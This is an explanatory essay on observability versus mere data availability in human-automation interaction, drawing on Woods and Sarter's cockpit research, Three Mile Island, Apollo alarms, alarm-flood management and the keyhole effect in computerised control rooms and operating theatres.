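# Data availability and observability in human interaction with automation

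## What Woods and Sarter mean by observability

In cognitive engineering, observability is how well a system's feedback helps people extract meaning from the available data. David Woods and Nadine Sarter contrast it with data availability, which is the mere presence of data in some form in some location. A number on the fourth page of a computer display and a line in a log file are both available. Neither makes the system observable if the people in charge of it have no reason to look there, or if they must combine what they find with five other pieces of data to make sense of it.

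Cognitive engineering studies the mental work that people do with machines in places such as cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres, and looks for designs that support it. Sanderson's *Understanding Cognitive Work* describes the tradition that Woods advocated with colleagues, in particular Erik Hollnagel and Emilie Roth. One of its basic ideas is that people and their machines form a single unit, called a joint cognitive system, and that many failures lie in the coordination between them. At Ohio State University, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, including Sarter, treated "human error" as a symptom of deeper problems in design, training and organisation in *Behind Human Error* (1994).

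The interest in observability came out of research on airline pilots. Woods and Sarter's 1998 report for NASA, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together their simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports. Crews repeatedly encountered automation surprises, in which the automation did something they did not expect or failed to do something they expected. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's understanding of it had gaps, and feedback about its present and future behaviour was weak. Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent, which might leave them little time to recover. They seldom discovered it from the displays that carried data about the automation.

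Woods and Sarter describe "going sour" accidents, in which people and automation between them turn a minor event into a serious one. Reviewers of such an accident tend to ask why nobody put the pieces together when all the necessary data was available, and Woods and Sarter use that question to recognise accidents of this kind. The reviewers already know which data mattered. The distinction between availability and observability is meant to describe the position of the crew, who did not know this.

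### The definitions

Woods and Sarter write that observability "refers to the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data". Two months later, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) used the same definition almost word for word in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force on the problems of intelligence analysts.

Woods and Sarter treat a display as more observable when it demands less work, although their definition, read literally, means the opposite. Their usage is clear from their example of "very low observability", the small labels that tell airline pilots which mode the automation is in. A mode is a configuration that determines how an automated system behaves and interprets inputs. They chose the labels because pilots have trouble keeping track of mode changes.

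In the Air Force report, Woods and colleagues explain why the gap between data availability and observability keeps growing. Computers have multiplied the data that people can collect and call up, while people's ability to interpret it has grown slowly, if at all. They call this the data availability paradox. Everyone in a field of work agrees that more access to data is a benefit in principle, but they also complain that they can no longer find what matters to them. Woods and colleagues add that most accident investigations find, in some form, that the necessary data was physically present but nobody could assemble it. This is their impression, and they give no count to support it.

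Woods and colleagues think the main difficulty in data overload is that nobody knows beforehand which data will turn out to be informative. In their view, two common diagnoses miss this. One is clutter, which leads designers to remove items from the screen. The other is a shortage of time, which leads designers to hand some of the reading to software. Woods and colleagues see some merit in the second.

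### Why a datum has no fixed meaning

On this account, information is a relation between data, the world the data refers to, and an observer with expectations, intentions and interests. In the journal version of the report, Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) say that meaning lies in the "relationships of data to interests and expectations". The resulting difficulty, which they call context sensitivity, is that a datum's meaning depends on other data, past events, and the observer's goals and expectations.

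In 1997, for example, many news reports from the civil war in Zaire contained the same basic fact, that a town had fallen to the rebels, but it mattered for different reasons. Lubutu's fall mattered because the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group, Lubumbashi's because control of mineral resources was at stake, and Kasindi's because it showed that Ugandan allies had crossed the border. An analyst who only counted captured towns would have had all the data but missed most of what was going on.

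The most detailed example in the report is the message "valve X is closed" from an industrial plant. The table shows how the reader's understanding of the message changes as they learn more about the plant.

| What the reader also knows | What "valve X is closed" then means | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | One component is in a certain state | Nothing yet |
| The valve should be open in the current mode of operation | A component is in the wrong position | Correct the position |
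| The valve lies on path A, which can supply reservoir H | The plant may be unable to supply H by that path | Restore the path, or plan without it |
| Path A is in use now, and the flow is below target | A process under way is failing | Repair the flow, or deal with the effects |
| Another path can supply H, or H does not matter at present | The fault is minor for now | Leave it and attend to more important goals |

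The wording of the message is the same in every row. An operator who sees only the message has to supply the rest from memory or other screens, which is the cognitive work in the definition. A plant diagram that showed the valve on its path, the actual flow beside the target, and the level in the reservoir would spare the operator a good part of this work.

The same alarm can mean different things to operators at different stages of solving a problem, even when the plant is in the same state. To operators who believe that all is well, the alarm is a sign that something has gone wrong. Operators who are already looking for the cause of a fault may treat it as evidence for one explanation, or as a reason to think of new ones. If they have settled on an explanation and are carrying out a repair, the alarm may be the first hint that the explanation is wrong.

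This is a problem for any scheme that sorts data by importance in advance. Woods and colleagues describe a nuclear power plant accident scenario that is hard because the critical data item is usually unimportant. Moving that item to a secondary screen would have been the right decision on almost every other day. Developers reply that users can always call the item up, but the hard part is coming to suspect that it matters.

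### The noticing test and the three properties

Woods and Sarter's test for observability, called the noticing test here, is whether the displays, taken together, help "practitioners notice more than what they were specifically looking for or expecting". For example, the displays pass if a control-room operator notices that a tank level has started to fall while checking a pump's temperature. If the level appeared only when the operator asked for it, the display would, on Woods and colleagues' account, only have made the data available.

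The test sets a high standard, but people routinely meet it outside the control room. Their attention follows their goals and also shifts to new events. They respond more to contrast and change than to absolute levels, and they can notice when an expected change doesn't happen. They also see organised wholes. Woods and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who looked out of a window and remarked that in theory there might be 327 nuances of brightness and colour in the view, but he saw sky, house and trees. A screen full of separate numbers is like the 327 nuances without the sky, house and trees. Woods and colleagues therefore think that adding marks to a display can reduce clutter if the marks group the data into things a person recognises.

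For the cockpit, Woods and Sarter turn this into three properties that new forms of feedback should have:

- It should be transition-oriented, which means that it shows events and changes as well as the present state.
- It should be future-oriented. Existing displays mostly showed the current configuration, and the authors wanted pilots to see what should happen next and when.
- It should be pattern-based, so that a pilot can scan it at a glance and pick up an abnormal condition without reading each item and adding up the results.

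Their model for a good display is the moving map that airliners already used for horizontal navigation. It shows the aircraft, the planned route and the coming turns in one picture, so a pilot can quickly see that the aircraft is about to go somewhere it should not. They thought a similar picture for climbs and descents would probably help, but expected it to be much harder to design because the problem has four dimensions. The three properties are design goals that they inferred from the failings of existing displays. They did not present them as trial results, and they called on the industry to build prototypes and test them with crews.

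They also warned against the most obvious remedy, adding an indication or alarm for each problem as it comes up. Each addition makes more data available but also competes with the other signals for the crew's attention, so the additions together can leave the crew worse off. Woods and Sarter wanted designers to work out one integrated solution for related problems.

The same ideas appear in current guidance. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviewed 120 articles and derived fourteen rules for designing machines that work with people. One rule is based on the observation that people may not perceive or understand a signal even when it is present. Another is to present data in visible patterns that look different when something unexpected happens. A third is to show each value in relation to past values and future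 expectations. The paper's example is a marathon runner in hospital whose resting heart rate is below the alarm threshold, so the alarm keeps going off. Anyone who sees the runner's normal rate beside the reading will realise that the threshold is wrong for this patient.

Jalaeian and colleagues also match the form of a display to the uncertainty of the work. They recommend icons and pop-ups triggered by a condition for simple, predictable settings, and graphs that are always present for complex, uncertain ones. Eight practitioners tried out the rules in the first round and thirteen in the second, and the researchers revised the wording after each round. These trials are evidence that designers can apply the rules, but they did not measure whether people who use the resulting displays notice more.

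### Observability in control theory

Engineers also use "observability" for a mathematical property that Rudolf Kálmán introduced for linear systems, which can be called "formal observability". It concerns whether someone can compute a system's internal state from a record of its outputs. Software companies tend to quote this definition too, as Hebert notes in *Data Availability Isn't Observability*. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines a system as observable if its inputs and outputs uniquely determine its initial state.

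Linear systems have a simple test for observability. The state is a list of n numbers, x. A matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, so that dx/dt = Ax, and a matrix C describes what the sensors measure, so that the output is y = Cx. (Known inputs can be ignored because their effect can be subtracted.) Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives one tall matrix. Its first block relates the state to the measurements, the second relates the state to the measurements' rate of change, and so on. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning it has n independent rows, enough to solve for all n unknowns.

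Suppose a tank has a slow, constant leak, and a sensor measures the level but not the leak. The state consists of the level h and the leak rate r, with dh/dt = −r and dr/dt = 0. So A has the rows (0, −1) and (0, 0), C is the single row (1, 0), and CA = (0, −1). The stacked matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are independent, so its rank is 2 and the system is formally observable. From readings of 80.0, 79.6 and 79.2 per cent a minute apart, it is easy to calculate that the tank is losing 0.4 percentage points a minute. The system would not be observable if the sensor measured only the leak. C would then be (0, 1) and CA would be (0, 0), and no record of the leak, however long, would show how full the tank was.

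An operator looks at a display that reads 79.2, which looks healthy. To find the leak, the operator must recall or look up the earlier readings, subtract, and know that the level should be steady. To see why the leak matters, the operator must also know that the low limit is 60 and divide the remaining 19.2 points by 0.4. A second display might give the operator all of this directly by reading "falling 0.4 a minute, expected steady, low limit of 60 in 48 minutes". Formal observability is the same for both displays because the rank depends only on A and C, and it would still be 2 if the readings went into a file that nobody opened.

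Nothing in the two matrices corresponds to the words "expected steady". If the operators were draining the tank on purpose, the same readings would mean the job was going to plan. The mathematics gives the rate of fall, but a person, or a display programmed with the plan, has to supply the reason for calling it a leak.

The second display only partly meets Woods and Sarter's standards. It has the first two properties because it shows a change and what will follow from it, but someone has to read it. A trend line sloping out of a shaded band would be easier to notice from across the room.

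Control theorists who design displays know about this gap and deliberately set it aside. Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, treat a user interface as the output of a linear system and the human as a special kind of observer. Their method picks the smallest set of measurements that is enough for the task, and shows more measurements to users who trust the automation less. They apply it to a standard test model of a power grid. They assume that an aware user can reconstruct the outputs and their rates of change, and they consider only what information the interface contains, not how it appears.

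In one of their smaller examples, the task is to keep a robot that moves along a line above a minimum speed. An interface that shows only the robot's position meets their condition for situation awareness, because speed is the rate of change of position and they assume that the user can work it out. For Woods and Sarter, observability is supposed to describe the effort of working it out. The two approaches can still be useful together. A designer can use the formal check to find out that the chosen sensors will never provide enough information to answer a question, in which case rearranging the screen will not help. The check is of no further use once the sensors are good enough.

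### Work, noticing, and whose property it is

Woods and Sarter define observability in terms of the cognitive work needed to interpret data, but they test it by what people notice, and a display can meet one criterion while failing the other. Everyone in a room notices a buzzer that could signal any of forty faults, but they still have nearly all the work of interpretation to do. A clear diagram on a page that nobody has opened would take little effort to understand, but it does nothing to draw anyone's attention.

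The most sensible way to reconcile them is to count the decision to look as part of the work. Woods and Sarter's description supports this, since they say that observability comes from an interplay between a user who knows when to look for what and a system that structures data to guide attention. On this reading, the noticing test checks the part of the work that a person is least able to begin unprompted. Passing it is necessary for high observability but not sufficient, as the buzzer shows. It also follows that a page which appears only on request can be excellent in every other way and still leave the user to realise that it is needed.

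The NASA report gives no unit for measuring the work and no threshold for noticing "more". Almost any display will sometimes show somebody something unexpected, so a pass-or-fail test is hard to defend. The test makes more sense as a comparison, in which an evaluator gives similar people the same situation with two different displays and sees who notices more of what matters, and how soon.

Woods and Sarter are also somewhat loose about what observability is a property of. They speak of "displays with very low observability", as though it belonged to the equipment, but they also say that the term describes a relationship among data, observer and context. If information is a relation, the second formulation has to be the basic one, as a printout from a radio telescope shows. In August 1977 Jerry Ehman was reading fifty columns of characters, one for each radio channel, with a new entry every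 twelve seconds to show how far the signal stood above the background. Digits ran up to 9, and letters continued the scale from 10. In one column Ehman found the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The signal had risen to thirty times the background level and died away as a fixed source in the sky would while the telescope swept past it. Anyone without the training would see only a scatter of letters and digits. Woods and colleagues use the printout to show that people can find meaning in a large field of data even through a crude display, and that this ability is fragile when it depends so heavily on expertise.

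The observer's place in an organisation also matters. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) applies the control-theory term to whole organisations and argues that observability there depends on communication. In one case, fast-food restaurants cleaned their floors with an enzyme-based product that hot water deactivates, and 62 per cent of the employees who used it reported mopping with warm or hot water. Employees could feel the water's temperature as they mopped, but they typically did so during the night shift, when the managers responsible for training were generally absent.

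Observability depends partly on the situation. Woods and Sarter use the term "escalation principle" for the way demand for monitoring, information and communication rises as a situation becomes more troubled and faster-paced. A display that an operator can interpret easily in routine conditions may require more work than the same operator can spare in an emergency.

Observability therefore depends on the display, the user and the situation together. "This display has low observability" is shorthand for a claim about the people who normally use it and the conditions they meet. Under this definition, a manufacturer can always answer criticism of a display by saying that better training would have made it observable. Woods and Sarter do want more investment in training, but they found that telling pilots to watch the mode labels more closely was generally ineffective. They also thought it a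 mistake to expect training to make up for complexity that designers had built in.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair observability with a second requirement, directability, which is how easily people can redirect automation while it works without taking over completely. If a pilot can see that the automation is heading for trouble but can only switch it off, the automation is observable but not directable.

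## Control-room alarms at Three Mile Island and in Apollo

Alarms are a hard case for the distinction between data availability and observability because they signal changes without anyone having to request the information, even to people who are busy with something else. That is much of what Woods and Sarter want from feedback, but operators in some well-known emergencies had a great many alarms and got almost no help from them.

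### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania used water under high pressure to carry heat away from its core. A tank called the pressuriser, which normally held a cushion of steam above the water, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far. On the morning of the accident, equipment failures pushed the pressure up. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the valve opened as expected but did not close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

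A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they did not heed signs of a leak.

Emergency pumps started automatically and forced in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators had learned to hold that level at a specified value, and they worried that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, the level there can rise while the system as a whole loses water. The core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut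 the flow.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the Three Mile Island accident. Woods and colleagues quote one operator as saying afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

Woods and Sarter's claim is about data that people had but could not use, so only some of the trouble in the control room supports it. Other data was missing, and the valve light was misleading.

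| Source of data | What was wrong with it | Could a better display of the same data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 alarms | Operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones and pick out the rest | Yes |
| Key indicators on the back of the control panel | Operators working at the front could not see them | Yes |
| The printer that logged alarms | It fell more than an hour behind events, and lost data when it jammed | Yes for the delay, no for the lost data |
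| Pressuriser level and system pressure | Operators took the rising level to mean too much water | Yes, if it had related the two |
| Instruments that went off scale | They gave no reading in the range that mattered | No, the plant needed instruments with a wider range |
| The relief-valve light | It showed the command and not the valve's position | No, the valve needed a sensor of its own |

The level and pressure measurements are the best evidence for the claim, because both existed and together they pointed to a leak that neither revealed alone. The same combination had appeared in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open there too, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power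 and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, also saw the danger. Nobody passed the warning on to the companies that ran the plants. The explanation of the pattern was therefore available, much like the data, but in documents that the operators had no reason to know about.

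It is hard to say how much of the damage better displays would have prevented, because the President's Commission also found that the operators' training was deficient and that key emergency procedures were inadequate. But it clearly faulted the control room. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. It had also never systematically checked how the control room would serve people in a serious accident. After an incident in April 1978, one of the operators complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company took no corrective action.

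The investigators were better off than the operators in one respect, because Babcock & Wilcox had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. The recorder preserved a large amount of information that was useful for analysing the accident.

### Why alarms multiply when time is short

The late printer illustrates the escalation principle, that the demands on people rise with the trouble and tempo of a situation. Suppose that a printer can type 15 alarms a minute. On a quiet day, with a few alarms an hour, each one appears on paper at once. Then a fault sets off 30 alarms a minute. The queue grows by 15 alarms a minute, so after an hour 900 are waiting and the next alarm will appear an hour late. If alarms arrive at rate a and the printer types at a lower rate p, the delay after time t is t(a/p − 1). These rates are invented, but any printer of this kind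 will keep up in every test run on a normal day.

Alarms arrive in bursts because the parts of a plant affect one another. A stuck valve lowers the pressure, the low pressure starts pumps, the pumps change flows and levels elsewhere, and each measurement that crosses a limit sets off its own alarm. As the disturbance spreads, the alarms multiply, and operators have less time to interpret each one because their other work grows too. Unlike a mechanic, who can take a broken machine out of service to study it, they have to keep a running plant safe while they find out what is wrong with it. They also have to follow procedures, call for help, and explain the situation to whoever arrives.

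ABB's *Tens, hundreds or thousands?* reports that operators in power generation typically deal with 2,000 alarms a day and 350 in a ten-minute peak. ABB sells alarm-management systems, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Its figures average one alarm every 43 seconds over the day and one every 1.7 seconds in the peak, a rate about 25 times as high. Rates in a major nuclear incident may be higher still. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute, or up to five a second.

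Unlike a printer, an operator can skip alarms. But to skip them safely, the operator has to know which ones can wait, and working that out is most of the work of interpreting them.

### Apollo's alarm lights and the 1202

Woods and colleagues give two examples of how little an alarm may mean by itself, both from Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox's history of the Apollo programme.

When lightning struck Apollo 12 in November 1969, all the alarm lights came on, and a controller recalled that "the lights were absolutely no help at all". A light can help identify a fault only if it would have stayed off under some other fault. When all the lights are on, each correctly indicates that something is abnormal, but nobody can tell from them what happened. Designers who provide one light for each fault in effect assume that faults will occur one or two at a time.

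Four months earlier, as Apollo 11's lunar module descended towards the moon, a buzzer sounded, a warning light came on and the astronauts' computer display showed the code 1202. An astronaut read it out, and one controller asked, "What's a 1202?" Shortly before the mission, controllers had found out about a set of computer alarms linked to the astronauts' displays and had struggled to decide what to do about them. An alarm could have a trivial cause or one that called for an immediate abort. Memorising the numbers did not help, because a single number could mean many different things.

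The controllers therefore wrote themselves rules, which came to roughly this:

- If the alarm happens only once, ignore it.
- If it happens repeatedly but the other indicators are fine, ignore it.
- If it happens repeatedly and the other indicators are not fine, abort the landing.
- For certain alarms, abort even if they happen once.

Under rules like these, the meaning of a code depends on how often it has come up and on what else is happening. This is context sensitivity, as with the closed valve, but here people had to work out the meaning during a landing. Two identical 1202 alarms could call for opposite decisions. The astronauts' display gave only the code, so the controllers had to supply the count, the state of the other indicators and the rule. They could interpret the alarms mainly because of their preparation, and the landing went ahead.

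How mission control divides its work may also help. Woods and colleagues describe the later Space Shuttle control room as the most notable success of what they call a watch organisation, in which each person monitors one part of the system and reports to a supervisor who combines the reports. Many people with long experience thus share the work of interpretation. This is an expensive way to make up for poor displays, and Woods and colleagues point out that organisations under economic pressure have been cutting back on that experience.

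### Three remedies and what goes wrong with them

Woods and colleagues examine three common ways to reduce a flood of alarms. They call these "finesses" because each makes the problem smaller without dealing with context, and they report that designers have tried all three in alarm systems with minimal success.

One way to deal with too much data is to show less of it. In the early 1980s, guidelines specified how full a screen should be, and one put the optimum at 18 per cent of the pixels lit. A more lasting approach is to move some data to secondary displays, but this gives people more screens to search. The designer also has to decide what to move before knowing what will happen. Laurent Kabila, for instance, was a minor opposition figure in Zaire until he emerged, to general surprise, as leader of the rebels in the civil war. His ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders, which dated from when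 they were rebels themselves, then became a key to understanding his rise. An analyst trimming the files a few years earlier would have had good reason to discard that information.

Designers can also keep all the data but rank it, typically by assigning each item to one of two or three levels of importance and giving the top level the most prominent place. This requires comparing very different kinds of data on a single scale, which inevitably favours some situations over others. The 1202 alarm has no correct place on such a scale. Ranking it as urgent would push controllers towards abandoning a good landing over a single harmless alarm, but if it ranked as minor, they might overlook a repeated alarm while other readings were going bad. A warning that becomes more urgent as a condition worsens avoids some of this problem, but only for the one condition it measures.

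Both remedies make some of the data available only on request, including alarms that operators would otherwise have received automatically. Woods and colleagues distinguish a filter, which blocks whatever it does not select, from a spotlight, which makes the selected data easier to see and leaves the rest in view. They prefer the spotlight because people need to stay sensitive to what they are not looking at, so that they can shift their attention when circumstances change or recover from mistakes.

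The third remedy is to let a machine decide what matters at the moment. Diagnostic programs at first relied on people to pick out the significant findings and enter them. In the mid-1980s, developers connected the programs directly to the sensors of running processes. The programs then began a full diagnosis for every change in the data, and the overload bogged them down immediately. To get them working, developers had to add a first stage that picked out unexpected changes, including changes that should have happened and did not. This stage needed a model of what was acting on the process at the time, so giving the job to a computer had not removed the need to take context into account.

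This episode is also evidence against rejecting the remedy outright, because the extra stage did give the programs a way to cope. A machine can take context into account if it has a good enough model, and a failure in the 1980s is weak evidence about how good such models can become. Woods and colleagues' other objections depend less on the machine's ability. Operators have to supervise the machine as well, at a moment when they have the least attention to spare. They may also be unable to tell how it makes its choices. People who use search engines often prefer to sort documents by date or source, because they understand that order and cannot see where the "relevance" score came from. The problem is worse with alarms, because an operator who does not know why the machine leaves some out cannot tell whether silence means that all is well.

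### The case for filtering

None of this shows that operators would do better without filters. Nobody can read 300 alarms a minute, so most will go unread with or without a filter, and a considered rule for leaving some out may well be better than leaving the choice to chance.

Suppose a fault sets off 200 alarms, one of them crucial, and the operators have time to read 20. If they read 20 at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the crucial one. Now suppose a filter shows only the 20 alarms that the designers ranked highest, and these include the crucial one in nine emergencies out of ten. The overall chance of seeing it rises to 90 per cent, but in the tenth emergency it falls to zero. Real operators choose better than at random, so the example overstates the filter's benefit, but it shows how both supporters and critics of filtering can be right. Filtering helps in most emergencies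 but does harm in those the designers did not foresee, which are likely to be the ones for which operators have had the least training.

Much of the industry has accepted the case for filtering alarms. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, notes that hundreds of alarms often occur in the first several minutes after a nuclear plant shuts down suddenly or suffers a similar upset. It gives this overload as a reason to process alarms before they reach the operators, since so many alarms make it harder to convey anything important.

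An experiment gives this some support. Stanton tested how well people detect target alarms among others, and found that detection depended on how fast the alarms appeared but not on what share of them were targets. This suggests that filtering helps by slowing the stream of alarms rather than by raising the share of targets. The experiment doesn't resolve the objection about context, however, because its targets were fixed in advance, whereas operators in a real emergency have to work out which alarms matter.

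Stanton also cites a study in which only 7 per cent of alarms led to any action. Some of the other 93 per cent may still have been useful, for example by confirming that a repair was working. Counting actions doesn't measure this, so the figure alone doesn't show that most of those alarms should be removed.

Regulators have put more weight on having fewer alarms in the first place. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, advises that every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response. It mentions the refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before a major incident. By the HSE's principle, a signal that calls for no response should not be an alarm. Removing such alarms is safer than ranking alarms, as long as operators can still see the data behind the signal.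 ABB notes that several industrial standards, including EEMUA 191, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, also aim to match the number of alarms to what an operator can handle.

Alarm floods still occur despite such guidance. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* describes an oil refinery operator who turns on an automatic control system at the start of a shift, while the plant is running well. In the next five minutes 230 alarms go off, then 290 in the five minutes after that, and half an hour into the event the count reaches 340 in five minutes. At least 1,300 alarms go off over the half-hour. The magazine compares alarm management to losing weight, because everyone knows what to do but not everyone is willing to do it. If so, persistent floods are weak evidence against the standards, since many plants may never have applied them properly.

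Woods and colleagues themselves see promise in a kind of selection that uses context, which they call "sharpening". Where engineers understand well how circumstances change the importance of an item, a program can work out its importance from related data. The rules for the 1202 would have suited this approach, since a computer can count repetitions and check other indicators. Such rules cover only the situations that somebody has thought of, but the Tennessee Valley Authority's engineer had analysed the chief warning sign at Three Mile Island, a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, more than a year before the accident. A program could have flagged that combination from measurements the plant already took.

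## The keyhole effect in control rooms and operating rooms

A dial on a control-room wall shows one reading in one place all the time. Computerised control rooms replaced many such instruments with a few screens, on which operators could call up a large number of pages. Every reading could remain available. An operator who wanted the level in a tank could choose the right page, which might also show a graph of the past day that no dial could offer. But while the operator looked at that page, nearly all the others were out of sight.

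The keyhole effect is the difficulty of knowing where to look when only a small part of a large body of data is visible at a time. Suppose a plant's computer has 400 pages and the operator has four screens, so that 99 per cent of the pages are out of view at any moment. If the operator spends five seconds on each set of four, a complete round takes 500 seconds, and a fault that starts just after its page has passed will stay out of sight for more than eight minutes. In practice, operators open the pages they have a reason to check, so the effect is worst for problems they have no reason to suspect.

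The old instrument walls were crude, but Woods and colleagues think they helped. Each reading had a fixed position, and labelled lights called annunciators came on when a measurement crossed a limit. Computerisation removed these aids while the number of displays grew enormously.

### Peripheral vision and the goggles

The human eye sees fine detail only in a small area at the centre of its view, so an operator facing a wall of dials also has to read them one at a time. But peripheral vision, though poor for reading, is good at picking up movement and things that have just appeared, and hearing covers directions where the eyes are not pointing. If a needle swings at the far end of the panel, the operator can look over at it and then read the value. This lets the operator stick to a task and still leave it when something more important happens.

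Woods and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment that Woods and Watts used in 1997. A person tries to move about while wearing goggles that block peripheral vision and leave a view only a few degrees wide. The wearer can still inspect anything in the room by turning their head, but they have to remember where the chair was and think to check whether somebody has come in.

Perception researchers have run similar experiments, using a movable aperture that shows an observer only part of a scene. People found various visual tasks difficult under these conditions. As Woods and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments had other purposes, so they only roughly indicate how much losing a parallel view matters in a control room.

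Turning one's head while wearing the goggles is quick and needs no instructions, whereas an operator at a computer screen may have to recall which menu leads to a page. But a designer can make every page show a signal when there is trouble elsewhere, which the goggles do not allow. The keyhole effect therefore depends on the design of the screen as well as its size. A larger screen would not help much if it were full of numbers that all looked alike.

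### How the idea developed

Woods described the problem in 1984, when he introduced the concept of visual momentum. *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012) defines this as the extent to which an interface supports people as they move between the information-seeking activities that their work requires. A person who opens a new page quickly sees how it relates to the last one if visual momentum is high, but has to reorient if it is low. The concept applies to moves between screens, between parts of one screen, and within a single display.

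Visual momentum makes it easier to move between displays once someone has decided to do so. *Behind Human Error* emphasizes the decision more. Woods and colleagues describe an artificial intelligence system of the time that diagnosed process faults and displayed its data in windows on one screen. Normal values were white. A value turned red while the system was testing the corresponding component, and purple once the system had judged it abnormal.

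An operator who noticed a purple number knew that something was wrong, but not in what way or why the system considered it important. The next steps were all up to the operator:

- decide whether the change was expected, and whether it was worth interrupting other work for
- think of other data that would help to explain it
- remember where that data was, and get there through the menus
- find the relevant item on the new display and relate it to the items already seen
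- close windows that were no longer needed, before they hid something new

When a display shows related readings one at a time, Woods and colleagues call it serial access to highly related data. At Three Mile Island, neither the level reading nor the pressure reading revealed the leak on its own. Operators who see two such readings side by side may notice that the values are moving in opposite directions. If the readings are on separate pages, an operator has to suspect a connection before comparing them. Anyone who reads a long trace of an AI agent's steps one screen at a time has a similar problem.

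Woods and Watts's 1997 work is also relevant to filtering as a remedy for alarm floods. When designers move data to secondary pages, users have to do extra searching, which Woods and colleagues call the "keyhole catch". A designer who tests the pages one by one will see the improvement but miss the extra searching.

### A new monitor in the operating theatre

In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996), the anaesthetist Richard Cook and Woods observed the introduction of a computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. They followed its use through 22 operations on the heart or chest, most of them with cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. They used process tracing, reconstructing step by step what people attended to and did.

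*Healthcare information systems* (Lintern and Motavalli, 2018) describes a system that replaced four single-sensor devices and put all the data on one screen. Anaesthetists used a touch screen with several layers of menus to rearrange the windows and choose between different views of the same information.

Cook and Woods found that the system created new mental and physical work, which tended to pile up when the physicians were already busiest. They call this pattern clumsy automation. It follows from the escalation principle, because an anaesthetist whose patient is in trouble needs more data and so has to operate the display more. The same menus are little trouble in a quiet period.

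Physicians had to keep clearing the screen because windows could cover readings they needed to watch. An anaesthetist could also look at the right part of the right screen and still not see how far blood pressure had dropped. When a surgeon lifted the heart to feel its blood vessels, the pressure could fall rapidly, and the surgeon relied on the anaesthetist to call out the correct values. Lintern and Motavalli explain that the old device displayed a waveform by default, from which anaesthetists could easily infer these values. The new system displayed numbers by default, and these changed too slowly to keep up.

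Woods and colleagues report in *Behind Human Error* that the physicians adapted by settling on one layout with each kind of data in a fixed place, giving up much of the flexibility the designers had provided. In effect, this recreated something like the row of separate instruments that the new system had replaced. The physicians also tried to do their rearranging during calm periods, and they developed set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus.

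The physicians went to some trouble to get a fixed, parallel view, which is good evidence that they valued one. The study is weaker evidence of how much harm the keyhole effect does. Cook and Woods studied how people worked with one system and did not run a controlled comparison of two displays. The new system differed from the old devices in its displays, controls, degree of integration and automation, so the study does not isolate the effect of each difference. The physicians were also still learning to use the system, and some of their difficulties may have passed with practice.

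The study counts against the idea that access to data is enough. Woods and colleagues note that this system and others like it more or less met the usual guidelines, because the data was nominally available, legible and accessible. Someone checking the system against a list of required readings would have found them, and would have had no reason to ask how many menus the anaesthetist had to go through to reach a particular reading during an emergency.

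A related investigation in heart surgery, however, showed that separate instruments also have problems. It examined a device that controlled the flow of drugs for blood pressure and heart rate. Each device had three buttons and a small panel showing the target rate and messages, and a physician might set up as many as six for one operation. In several incidents, a device delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off or halted. The physicians saw the patient's condition change but did not realise the device was the cause. They responded with other treatments, and no patient was harmed.

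The panel showed little about what the device was doing or had recently done. When alarms recurred, physicians found it very hard to work out whether any drug had flowed between them. The device stayed in one place and nobody had to search through pages for it, but it was still difficult to observe, because a fixed position helps only if the information shown there is useful.

### Overviews, landmarks and fixed positions

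Most remedies for the keyhole effect restore some of the parallel view or make it easier to work without it. *Visual Momentum Redux* lists several among its keywords, including landmarks, overview plus detail, and the "long shot", a film term for a view of the whole scene.

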